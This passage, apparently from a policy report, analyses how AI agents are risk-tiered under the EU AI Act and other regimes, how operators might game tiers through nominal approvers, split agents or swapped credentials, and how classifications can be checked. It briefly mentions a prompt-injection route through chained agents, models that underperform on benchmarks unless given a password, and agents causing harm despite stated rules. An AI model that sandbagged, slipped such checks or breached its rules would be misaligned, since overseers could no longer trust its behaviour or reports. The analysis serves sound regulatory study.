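A general agent does whatever its user needs, so describing its purpose as "helping users" is accurate but too broad to identify any risks. A more specific purpose would misdescribe the product. The agent's misuses are also hard to list because it can combine actions in ways the developer never anticipated. A coding agent can do almost anything a computer can, so it has far more possible misuses than a coffee machine, which has only a few. Finally, the agent can change the probability and severity of harm by acting on its surroundings, for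 example by modifying a file that another system relies on.

The argument about purpose is convincing for general agents but not for the hiring agent, which has a clear purpose. The draft guidelines classify a general agent by assuming that it is intended for every use its provider has not excluded. This assumption makes risk assessment harder, because the provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks of its intended uses. For a general agent, that could mean assessing hiring, exam marking and credit scoring.

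Faroldi's argument about probability is less persuasive once the environment is fixed. The ROGUE-AI experiments, for example, estimated harm rates by rerunning agents in a fixed setting. Faroldi accepts that this kind of assessment can work for bounded agents and proposes two measures. One is the expected gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance. The other is simpler to illustrate:

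risk = sum of the probabilities that the agent breaks each constraint

Suppose the overnight coding agent must not delete customer records or send them outside the company. If it deletes records in 2% of runs and sends them out in 1%, its risk is 0.03 expected constraint violations per run. In the sandbox, the figure is zero because the agent can't reach customer records. Unlike intended purpose, this measure differs between the configurations. It would still need severity weights, since it counts a deleted database and a single leaked address as one violation each.

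For general agents, Faroldi proposes an approach closer to how the law governs people, in which developers would design agents to understand legal norms and treat them as reasons for action. Current evidence gives little support for relying on this. In the ROGUE-AI experiments, agents that had previously failed still caused harm in most runs when the team repeated the user's rule. Better training might produce agents that follow rules more reliably, but until someone demonstrates that, removing a permission is a much safer way to enforce a rule.

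*Regulating AI Agents* also criticizes the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clearly defined role. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, and a later version lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices. The losses were small, but the case shows a gap in Annex III. Running a shop is not on its list of uses, so an agent doing the same job with a much larger budget would not be high-risk either.

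Some of the high-risk duties also fit agents poorly, so putting an agent in the right class doesn't guarantee that the duties attached to it will make the agent safer. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which is easiest to measure when there is a correct answer. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Two reasonable officials could allocate the assistance differently, so testers would have no single correct answer to compare the agent's decisions with.

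### The case for classifying by use

The argument for the Act is that the same action can be harmless in one setting and life-changing in another. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal duties should depend on the domain it works in, what it does to outside systems, and whose rights it affects. Most agents have a similar architecture, so a regulator would learn very little from a class based on architecture.

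The hiring agent shows why an agent's use matters. If it systematically ranks older applicants too low, it can deprive many people of a job without changing any files. The recruiter sees a plausible list, the applicants see only a rejection, and restoring a backup won't give them back the opportunity. Schemes that score an agent by what it can write or delete would largely miss this harm. ARC accounts for it better, because applicants' personal data would probably score 3 on data sensitivity and put the agent in its high tier.

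There is also an economic reason for the law to concentrate on harms to outsiders. A company that loses its own database bears much of the cost, so it already has a reason to restrict the agent. A rejected applicant has no contract with the agent's vendor, often doesn't know an agent was involved, and can't choose a safer one. A regulator can therefore reasonably give the hiring agent more attention than the overnight one, even if a security team should do the opposite.

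This defence is weaker when a production failure also harms outsiders, such as customers who lose their records or hospitals and shops that depend on the service. Such harm can occur in any industry, so a list of sensitive uses will miss some of it.

Use and reach also overlap more than the two sides suggest. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's first task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, which is largely an inventory of reach. They recommend this because whether several other EU laws apply depends on what the agent does, whatever its class under the AI Act. The OECD's typology of agentic systems, which they also describe, uses both kinds of information, covering domain and scale of impact as well as autonomy and adaptiveness.

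### Traffic lights for tasks

Classifying tasks instead of agents would avoid some of these problems. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes a "traffic light" system in which the authorisation a task needs depends on its operational risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

For the coding agent, green might cover running tests in a sandbox, amber might cover a change to the staging server that needs approval, and red might cover deleting a production database. This example is hypothetical, but Dayos already sorts its IT tickets in a similar way.

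The traffic lights and the list are in the contract law part of the proposal, which covers whether an agent's autonomous actions are legally valid. This question arises in OpenAI's example of an invoice agent that renews a subscription without authority. A traffic-light rule could make the renewal conditional on a person's consent, whereas the AI Act's classes don't determine whether the company has to honour the contract.

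A list of forbidden acts requires no scoring. Many legal systems already require people to perform certain acts personally, such as making a will. The list would also work if an approver was tired or careless, because approval could not make a forbidden act valid. But it would cover only acts with legal effect, such as signing contracts, so the traffic lights would have to cover others, such as deleting a database.

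The lights also have two weaknesses. Amber relies on human approval, which stopped only a minority of dangerous actions in several of the experiments described earlier. Classifying tasks one at a time can also miss their combined harm. Many small wrong payments might each be rated green, so the system would need a limit on how much green work an agent can do before someone checks it.

Hacker and Holweg recommend regulating agents under the AI Act as AI systems with distinct obligations. They would focus oversight on the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their access to outside systems. This is a sensible place for controls, and it would let regulators examine risks that arise between agents, which are easy to miss when each agent has its own tier.

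### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued a policy document specifically for agents, the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China has systematically treated agents as a subject of governance in their own right, rather than as another application of language models.

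The Opinions define agents as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in a translation by the newsletter Sinocism. Autonomy is part of the definition, as it is in the EU Act, but unlike the Act, the Opinions also address how much authority an agent has over decisions.

PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes three tiers of authority for decisions. This scheme is closer to Hacker and Holweg's proposal than to the EU's classes because it classifies the agent's decisions rather than the product as a whole. The same agent could have broad authority over routine decisions and very little over consequential ones.

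The area of use matters in China too. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) counts 19 priority scenarios, in sectors such as energy, healthcare, the judiciary, education and banking. Several of these overlap with the areas in Annex III. But the Opinions are meant to promote agents as well as regulate them, so agents in a listed sector aren't necessarily dangerous.

The Opinions are non-binding guidance. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "implementation guidelines", and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as high-level opinions that prepare for later regulation. They are separate from the Chinese rules that came into force on 15 July 2026, so no duties under the Opinions began on that date.

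China may follow with binding duties. PolicyCN reports that the Opinions support mandatory standards in some sectors and that the authorities are exploring a registration platform for agents. *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026) describes plans for tiered governance and for testing and certification services. Certification could give China an outside check that most voluntary schemes lack, but its value would depend on whether testers examined an agent's permissions or only its documentation.

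### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's approach gives more responsibility to the organisation that uses the agent. IMDA's framework, published in January 2026, is voluntary and has no fixed legal classes. An organisation applies IMDA's likelihood and impact factors to each use, then decides which uses are acceptable and what controls they need. HKU calls this a bottom-up approach, in contrast to China's top-down one.

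This approach can easily distinguish the coding agent's three configurations, because the organisation knows which credentials it has given the agent. However, the organisation also benefits from a lenient assessment, and no regulator has to review it. The framework is therefore more useful to a company that wants to find its risks than to a regulator dealing with a company that does not.

UK regulators published a paper on agentic AI in March 2026, but it is not policy and creates no classes or duties, so organisations must still apply existing law, such as data protection rules, to their agents.

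### Who classifies, and who checks

| Approach | What triggers a duty | Who classifies | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | intended use in a listed area, or a safety role in a regulated product | the provider | market surveillance authorities |
| China's Opinions | nothing directly; later standards may create duties | the authorities set the decision tiers | testing and certification services are planned |
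| Singapore's framework | no legal duty; the organisation acts on its own risk assessment | the organisation using the agent | the organisation itself |
| Hacker and Holweg | a task's operational risk, or a legal act on the list | legislators, for the list | probably a court, if someone disputes the act |

Under the EU Act, the provider classifies its own system first, and for most Annex III uses no outside body has to approve the system before it goes on sale. Authorities can challenge the classification later. Schnitzer and colleagues' trials of a classification tool suggested that even providers trying to classify correctly may find it difficult.

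A larger difficulty for agents is that the provider rarely knows the final configuration. The vendor of a coding agent states its intended purpose, but the customer decides whether to run it in a sandbox or give it production credentials. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly describes model providers as having more technical expertise, and companies further down the chain as knowing more about the setting in which the agent is used.

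From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III systems will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk reports that they must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment if relevant details change. The assessment will draw on some of what the deployer knows, but it will apply only to systems already classified as high-risk, so a retailer that gives its coding agent permission to delete every customer's records will not have to do one.

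## How can operators get a lower tier without lowering the risk?

An operator can lower an agent's tier without lowering the risk by changing only the agent's description. For example, a company might let its overnight coding agent keep its production credentials but record the production database as a test copy. The agent may get the same lower tier as if the company had taken the credentials away, but it can still destroy every customer's records. A genuine change lowers at least one factor in the expected-harm formula by making wrong actions rarer, more likely to be stopped, or less harmful.

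Some real changes to an agent barely affect its risk. The table compares two ways of moving configuration C out of the middle tier of *Recursive Governance*, using the same invented losses as before. It assumes that removing the permission to delete lowers the impact score from 10 to 5 and limits the agent to reversible changes to the database.

| Change to the overnight agent | Score | Tier | Expected harm a month |
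| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.4 | middle | $45,000 |
| Remove the permission to delete | 12.4 | bottom | $900 |
| Add an approver who performs like Anthropic's paid testers | 10.4 | bottom | $43,000 |

The expected harm from the agent with the weak approver is almost 48 times as high as from the agent that can't delete anything, yet the formula gives it a slightly better score.

### What relabelling is worth

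Suppose the duties of a high tier cost an operator $100,000 a year and relabelling the agent costs $10,000. Relabelling then saves $90,000, unless the expected penalty exceeds that. The expected penalty is the chance that somebody detects the relabelling multiplied by what the operator then loses. A penalty of $180,000 removes the incentive if the chance of detection is 50%, but the penalty has to be $4.5 million if the chance is 2%.

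The penalty needed to deter relabelling is smaller when the operator has a cheap way to make the agent safer. If the operator could earn the lower tier by removing the credentials, at a cost of $40,000 a year in engineering time and lost convenience, relabelling would save only $30,000 compared with removing them. An expected penalty above $30,000 would then make the safer agent the better choice.

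Relabelling is most attractive when the harm falls on outsiders or is so rare that the operator expects never to see it. In the invented figures, the overnight agent causes $540,000 of expected harm a year. A company that believed those figures and bore the whole loss would remove the permission without a regulator requiring it.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. That maximum applies to banned practices, and the maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%. A chance of about 3% of a €15 million fine would outweigh a saving of €400,000, though a first offender would probably pay much less than the maximum. But fines deter only illegal conduct, and much relabelling may be legal.

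### Keeping the letter of the EU AI Act

Yew and her co-authors study conduct of this kind, which legal scholars call "avoision" because it falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They include a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, works against its purpose and benefits the company financially. They group the strategies by the company's aim and give an older parallel for each group.

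| Aim | Example under the AI Act | Older parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the Act's scope | send the AI's output to a person outside the EU, whose decision then affects people inside it | seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetic modification did not cover |
| Use an exemption | present commercial development as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
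| Choose a lighter category | market a system for schools as a general-purpose model | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a "light truck" |

Some of these routes are narrower than they look. The exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones, so publishing a hiring agent's code would not free the agent from the high-risk duties. The Commission's later draft guidelines also make it harder to present a system for schools as general-purpose, since they count every use the provider hasn't consistently excluded.

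Other strategies concern who counts as the provider, the party with the most duties. A customer that changes a product's intended purpose can take over the provider's duties, so a vendor has a reason to be "unimaginative" about what customers will do with the product. A customer can also take on those duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system, so it has a reason to adapt the system with written instructions rather than by retraining the model. Yew and colleagues note that the effect on the system's behaviour may be the same. The distinction is particularly weak for agents, because giving an agent a new credential doesn't change the model but can increase the possible damage far more than retraining does.

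The taxonomy is mostly a set of predictions. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act, which was still new, and they accept that courts may reject some of the strategies. It is a useful list of strategies to look for, but it doesn't show how often companies use them.

### The human veneer

A "human veneer" is a nominal reviewer whom a company places between an AI system and its effects to make the system look less autonomous. Yew and colleagues suggest that this might take a system outside the AI Act altogether. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and operating with some autonomy. A company could argue that a system that only gives advice, which a person is free to ignore, depends partly on a human and has no autonomy of its own. The risk might hardly change, because people tend to rely too much on such advice.

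This argument is a weak reading of the Act. The same definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system, so a system that only advises is probably still covered.

The veneer works much better against schemes that score autonomy by whether a person approves the agent's actions. The operator doesn't have to lie, because somebody really does click "approve". An employee who spends one hour a month approving the coding agent's 3,000 actions has 1.2 seconds for each, but the operator can truthfully answer yes on a form that asks only whether a person approves every action. A company may also sincerely expect its reviewer to catch mistakes, but the experiments on approval suggest that it will often be wrong.

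### How the same methods apply to agents

In the next table, "documented" means that recorded cases or experiments show a gap between an agent's description and its behaviour in use. "Inferred" means that the method follows from how the schemes work, but no case in the sources shows an operator using it. Even the documented cases don't show that anyone wanted a lower tier. Most tiering schemes are new and voluntary, so operators have had little to gain from gaming them.

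| Method | What improves on paper | What stays the same | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal approval gate | autonomy | most wrong actions go through | weak approval documented, motive inferred |
| One agent split into several | privileges and blast radius of each agent | what the agents can do together | inferred |
| Safe defaults that users switch off | autonomy | how the agent runs in practice | documented, motive inferred |
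| Uses excluded on paper | intended use | what customers do with the agent | inferred |
| Scheduled job presented as user-initiated | initiation mode | nobody is watching | inferred |

Splitting an agent is easiest when a scheme scores each agent separately. Suppose a company puts any agent that can spend more than $10,000 a day in its top tier. It could replace one agent that has a $40,000 daily limit with five that have $8,000 limits. Each would be below the threshold, but together they could still spend $40,000 a day. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, predicts that companies will divide or rebrand high-risk systems in this way, but the argument is conceptual and isn't supported by data.

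A split can also hide a dangerous combination. One agent could read bug reports from the public, a second could read customer data and a third could send messages to outside services. Each has only one of the three properties in Willison's attack, so each complies with Meta's Rule of Two. If they pass text freely to one another, an attacker's instruction can travel from the first to the second and the data can leave through the third. ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, which wouldn't reflect this risk, because no member is dangerous alone. Splitting is a safeguard only if something limits what the agents can pass on, for instance if the first agent can send the others only a bug's number and severity.

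The best-documented method is to ship a product with safe defaults. The vendor can describe the product accurately as it ships, and customers then change the settings, as many users of OpenClaw and Claude Code have done with approval prompts. Under a scheme that classifies products, the vendor will still get credit for a setting that many customers don't use.

Written exclusions have a similar weakness. A vendor can prohibit using its agent for hiring in every document it publishes, yet know from support requests that customers are using it to rank job applicants. The test in the draft EU guidelines is whether the vendor's documents are consistent with one another, which is easier to check than whether customers follow them.

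Initiation mode may be the easiest dimension to relabel. An employee could keep an agent out of AWS's Scope 4, the class for self-starting agents, by pressing a button at 5 p.m. that queues the whole night's work. The log would accurately record a human request for every run, but the agent would still work overnight without supervision.

An operator could also change where an agent is deployed by moving its server abroad. Yew and colleagues describe a case in which Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. An agent's tier should likewise depend on whom and what it can affect, wherever its server is.

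An operator could also get a lower tier by having the assessor test the agent with a restricted account and then deploying it with a broader one. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted cars with "defeat devices" that reduced emissions during testing. Yew and colleagues cite research in which language models learned to underperform on benchmarks unless the prompt contained a password, but an operator who switches accounts doesn't need to alter the model.

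### Uber's test drivers

Regulators have already dealt with companies that pointed to a human supervisor to avoid a stricter class. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California requires for testing autonomous vehicles. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, the head of Uber's self-driving programme argued that its cars were legally no different from a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, because they needed a trained operator to monitor them at all times. He also denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole.

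The permit cost $150, according to ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco*, so the fee can't explain Uber's refusal to get one. The article also reported that 20 companies already had permission to test. A week after the launch, California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars and offered to speed up a permit application, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Uber stopped the service.

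The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith rejected Uber's reading at the time and later explained why in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021). He points out that California has rules specifically for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver, which would apply to nothing if the driver's presence made a car non-autonomous. Smith distinguishes a system's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Uber's cars functioned as driver assistance, but Uber hoped they would eventually drive themselves and had put them on the road to develop that ability.

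A fatal crash in Arizona shows why a human monitor is a poor reason for a lower tier. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator to step in, rather than use emergency braking to make a crash less severe. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up at the road about one second before impact.

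Uber's procedures required operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, according to the NTSB's full report. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing was another factor.

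The crash shows that a trained monitor with one job and working controls can still fail when they need to intervene. A person who approves an agent's actions often has several jobs and sees less than that monitor could. The crash doesn't show that a Californian permit would have saved the pedestrian, since it happened in another state and the permit also relies on a human driver.

The comparison is weaker on enforcement. California could see Uber's cars, which ran on public streets under the company's name, and a video showed one of them going through a red light. The state could also take the cars off the road by revoking their registrations. Nobody outside a company can see its overnight agent, which usually needs no registration.

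### Tesla's Level 2 cars

Tesla has used a similar argument, with more success, to keep its cars outside California's rules for autonomous vehicles. It classifies its "Full Self-Driving" feature as Level 2 on the SAE scale, at which the driver must stay engaged, while California's definition of an autonomous vehicle starts at Level 3. If the DMV had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

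Smith agreed that the feature was functionally Level 2, but he argued that California's testing rules applied because Tesla was having selected customers test a system that it intended to make fully self-driving. Tesla made a more modest claim to the regulator, saying that it was "still firmly in L2", according to a DMV memo quoted by Reuters (Jin, 2021).

In July 2025, Tesla started a paid ride service in the San Francisco area. Tesla (2025) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that it had completed over 40,000 rides by the end of October, and that almost all of them used the feature at some point. In Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* (2026), a CPUC official says that Tesla holds the same type of permit as a limousine company. Waymo, whose cars have no driver, must give the CPUC data on every trip, including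 mileage and when a car gets stuck, but Tesla doesn't have to provide any of this.

There is a good case that Tesla is following the rules. A legally responsible driver sits behind the wheel, and the company says the system switches off if the driver stops paying attention. Tesla also reports crashes to the federal government. By October 2025, it had reported three involving the service and attributed none of them to the driving system. Tesla (2026) adds that it doesn't oppose reasonable rules for Level 2 cars in passenger services, as long as regulators consider them separately from those for autonomous vehicles.

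Even if the classification is correct, it leaves the public with less information. Tesla says drivers using Autopilot crash once every 6.36 million miles, compared with once every 702,000 miles for American drivers in general. The comparison doesn't adjust for the type of road or the age of the car, and outsiders can't use detailed trip data to check how the ride service performs. If reporting stops at a tier boundary, the public can therefore lose the evidence that would show whether the boundary is in the right place. The same problem arises with AI agents if logs and incident reports are required only for the top tier.

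Tesla also described its cars differently to customers. The California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* that it had decided the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. An agent vendor could likewise advertise an "autonomous employee" and tell an assessor that a person approves everything.

California's response has been mixed. The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* for them allows it to consider demonstrations, media reports and other regulators' findings when deciding whether a vehicle is autonomous. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers permits, exemptions and airports but not Level 2 cars.

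The analogy with agents has limits. A Tesla driver supervises one car, needs a licence and could be hurt in a crash, so has much stronger reasons to pay attention than someone approving database commands. Car regulators also have an established scale to argue about, whereas the levels in agent schemes have no agreed meaning.

### New York's hiring tools and 249-gram drones

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. Since July 2023, the city has required an annual bias audit for automated hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer can therefore exclude itself by concluding that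 its recruiters weigh the tool's ranking alongside everything else, even if in practice they just follow the ranking.

A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 examined the city's enforcement. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. This suggests that a regulator can easily miss violations when companies classify themselves. The audit doesn't show how many employers excluded themselves dishonestly, since some may not have known about the law and others may really have left the decision to people. An agent's operator would at least have logs that can show what the agent did, but they seldom show how much a ranking influenced a recruiter's judgement.

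Drones are a more encouraging precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires recreational users to register drones that weigh 250 grams or more. In 2019, the manufacturer DJI released the Mavic Mini, which weighs 249 grams. It also made a 199-gram version for Japan, where the limit was then 200 grams. DJI clearly designed the product around the rule, but the drone really is light, so at the same speed it hits with about a third of the energy of a 750-gram drone.

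A drone's weight is a good basis for its class because it contributes directly to the harm and anyone with a kitchen scale can check it. Few properties of an agent are as simple. Whether a credential permits deletion is nearly as simple, but how closely a person supervises the agent is not. A drone's weight can also change after the sale, since adding propeller guards takes a Mavic Mini over the limit. Safe defaults have a similar but larger problem, although in this case the accessory makes the drone safer and moves it into the stricter class.

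### Would there be less gaming without tiers?

Operators would still have an incentive to avoid oversight if the tiers were removed. If every agent had the same costly duties, operators could save money by claiming that their software wasn't an agent. In one version of this, which Yew and colleagues call "reverse AI washing", a company wraps an AI system in conventional software so that it no longer looks like AI. Operators could also carry out the duties only on paper, which Paz expects in any regime that rewards documents more than results.

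Tiers change who has an incentive to cheat. Suppose a uniform rule costs $50,000 for each of 1,000 agents, while a tiered rule costs $100,000 for each of the 100 most dangerous and nothing for the rest. All 1,000 operators could gain by evading the uniform rule. Only 100 could gain by evading the tiered rule, but each would save twice as much, and their agents most need oversight. The regulator would also have to find any dangerous agents relabelled as low-risk among the 900 that belong in the lower tier.

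A threshold can also make products safer, as it did with drones, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes sometimes lead to socially useful innovation. For agents, the outcome depends on what the threshold measures. If the top tier covers agents that can delete production data, the easiest honest way to get a lower tier is to remove that permission, which prevents the deletion even if nobody is monitoring the agent. If it covers agents that act without a person's approval, operators can most easily get a lower tier by paying someone to approve actions without reviewing them.

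## How can a classification be checked and kept current?

An agent's tier can become wrong when a team connects a new tool, an administrator grants a temporary permission and never withdraws it, a user switches off approval prompts, or a vendor replaces the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. This can happen without a code release, so a review triggered only by new releases would miss it. The paper recommends fresh approval whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's interface changes, or the agent starts delegating work to other agents.

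An annual review is often too slow. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 agents, and each has a 5% chance every month of changing in a way that affects its tier. About 46% of them would change between annual reviews. Reviewing agents only after such changes would take about 600 reviews a year instead of 1,000 and would keep the tiers current, but only if the organisation notices the changes.

DO-330 is a standard for the software tools that engineers use to build and test aircraft systems. As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains, a change to a tool invalidates its approval by default, and the company making the change has to show that the approval still holds. AI governance documents, by contrast, usually have no expiry conditions, so in effect they remain valid indefinitely.

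Fully reassessing an agent after every change would take a lot of work, because agents change far more often than aircraft tools. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, distinguishes between changes that void an assessment, changes that require partial retesting, and changes that have no effect. For the coding agent, gaining a production credential might void the assessment, adding a testing library might require a partial retest, and changing the display name would require no retesting.

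### What operators and developers declare

The easiest check is to ask the operator. The answer is much more useful if it is specific enough to disprove. For example, the claim "this agent cannot delete customer records" is false if the agent's credentials permit deletion, whereas "medium risk" is hard to disprove. The reliability profiles use specific claims about the agent's autonomy, where it may work, what it may do and which controls contain it. At the first of three levels of assurance, the institution compiles its own evidence. At the second, it tests the agent in the environment where the agent runs, and at the third, an independent assessor runs the same tests.

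Outsiders usually have much less information. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%). Missing safety information was most common for enterprise agents (66%), which often have access to a company's internal records.

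Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing was available for 23. Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than its underlying model. A regulator who relied on published material would therefore often know which model an agent uses but not whether anyone had tested the agent with its tools.

The Index distinguishes "none found" from "none", because a developer may run tests without publishing them. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. They read documentation and tried some demonstrations but did not test how the agents behaved, so the Index is better evidence about what developers disclose than about how safe their agents are.

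Even complete product documentation would not be enough to determine a deployment's tier. HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but customers can build agents that start automatically and work without approval. The customer can't inspect the underlying model, so a declaration about a deployed agent needs information from both the vendor and the customer.

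### What an assessor can read from code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tested whether assessors could rate agents from their source code without running them. This approach avoids the cost of a test environment and the risk that an agent does damage during testing. They examined the orchestration code, which passes information between the model, its tools and other agents.

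The taxonomy has two attributes for impact (actions and environment) and three for oversight, each with three levels. Three researchers applied it to ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Many of the ratings depend on specific settings, such as the one that determines whether an agent always waits for a person, consults one only about when to stop, or never waits.

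| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | conversation only | can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | restricted internet, memory and computing power | internet and the local machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | fixed sequence of steps | no limit on interactions between agents | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
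| Human involvement | always consults the user | never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | dashboards or explanations for users | no logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Five of the ten applications were at the highest level for all three of actions, environment and human involvement. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that safer defaults in a popular framework could improve many agents at once. Composio's code, however, consistently overrode the default that runs generated code inside a protected container.

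Agreement was lowest for actions, which is discouraging because actions are central to reach. The full list of actions is hard to establish because developers can add custom tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. The low kappa may also exaggerate the disagreement, since a few differences can lower kappa sharply when eight of ten applications belong in one category.

Code inspection misses much of what determines a deployment's risk. An assessor could see that the overnight coding agent connects to a database but may not be able to tell whether it is production or a test copy, because operators normally keep credentials outside the source code. A system can also have one agent that consults the user and several that don't. Feng and colleagues object that inspection doesn't capture how users and agents interact. Access is also an obstacle, because 23 of the 30 agents in the Index are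 fully closed-source.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company. They suggest the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as possible issuers.

The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. If the agent passed, the developer would store the certificate with the agent's other data, where people and other agents could read it. If it failed, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

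A certificate would apply to one technical specification, including the model, prompts and tools, and one operating environment. A change to either could invalidate it. For instance, a new tool that can modify a database creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. The developer would then have to apply again, although minor updates could go through a faster review.

Frequent changes could make certificate renewal unworkable. If a company changes an agent's prompts or tools every ten days and each renewal takes three weeks, the agent will almost never have a valid certificate. The company would have to stop improving the agent, ignore the requirement, or persuade the issuer that most changes are minor. An issuer that depends on developers' fees would have a reason to agree.

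It is difficult to prove that an agent will never exceed its certified autonomy level. An agent that asks for approval in 500 tests may fail to ask in the next situation, unless software blocks the action until someone approves it. The certificate also doesn't limit the agent's reach.

### Limits that software enforces

An organisation can ensure that an agent's declared class is accurate by preventing the agent from acting outside it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a certificate containing a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the agent's list of tools and their versions. Each time the agent requests access, software recalculates the hash and refuses the request if the hash has changed. Adding a payment tool would therefore block the agent's access until somebody approved the new list. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026)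 would also tie certificates to the agent's code and model version.

The fingerprint detects changes but doesn't show that the original class was right. For closed-source tools, it covers only the public description, so a vendor could change what a tool does without changing the fingerprint. By design, it excludes the agent's memories, where an attacker may have planted an instruction. It could also miss a change in a system the agent connects to, such as a database administrator giving the agent's account permission to delete records.

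Organisations with thousands of agents may need to enforce limits through the platform that runs them. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform, so there are far too many agents to assess each one in depth. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a separate profile for such a platform, stating a limit that no agent on it can exceed. Software would have to make prohibited actions unavailable. Testers could then try to exceed the limit from any agent, and one success would show that it does not hold.

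If the ceiling failed, every agent profile that relied on it would be void. That is inconvenient but correct, because a shared fault, such as an overly broad credential template, would affect all those agents at once.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe reducing dependence on any one limit by putting the agent inside successive layers of containment, from a sandbox and restricted file access to network restrictions, rate limits and spending caps. Tighter limits prevent some useful work, so someone has to find the tightest set that still lets the agent do its job.

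### Tracking dimensions instead of fixed tiers

Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Towards Adaptive Categories* that fixed categories suit agents poorly because an agent's role can change gradually. For example, a hospital might introduce a diagnostic system as an adviser and then find that doctors almost never overrule it. The system would still be officially classified as "advisory", although in practice it would be making many of the decisions.

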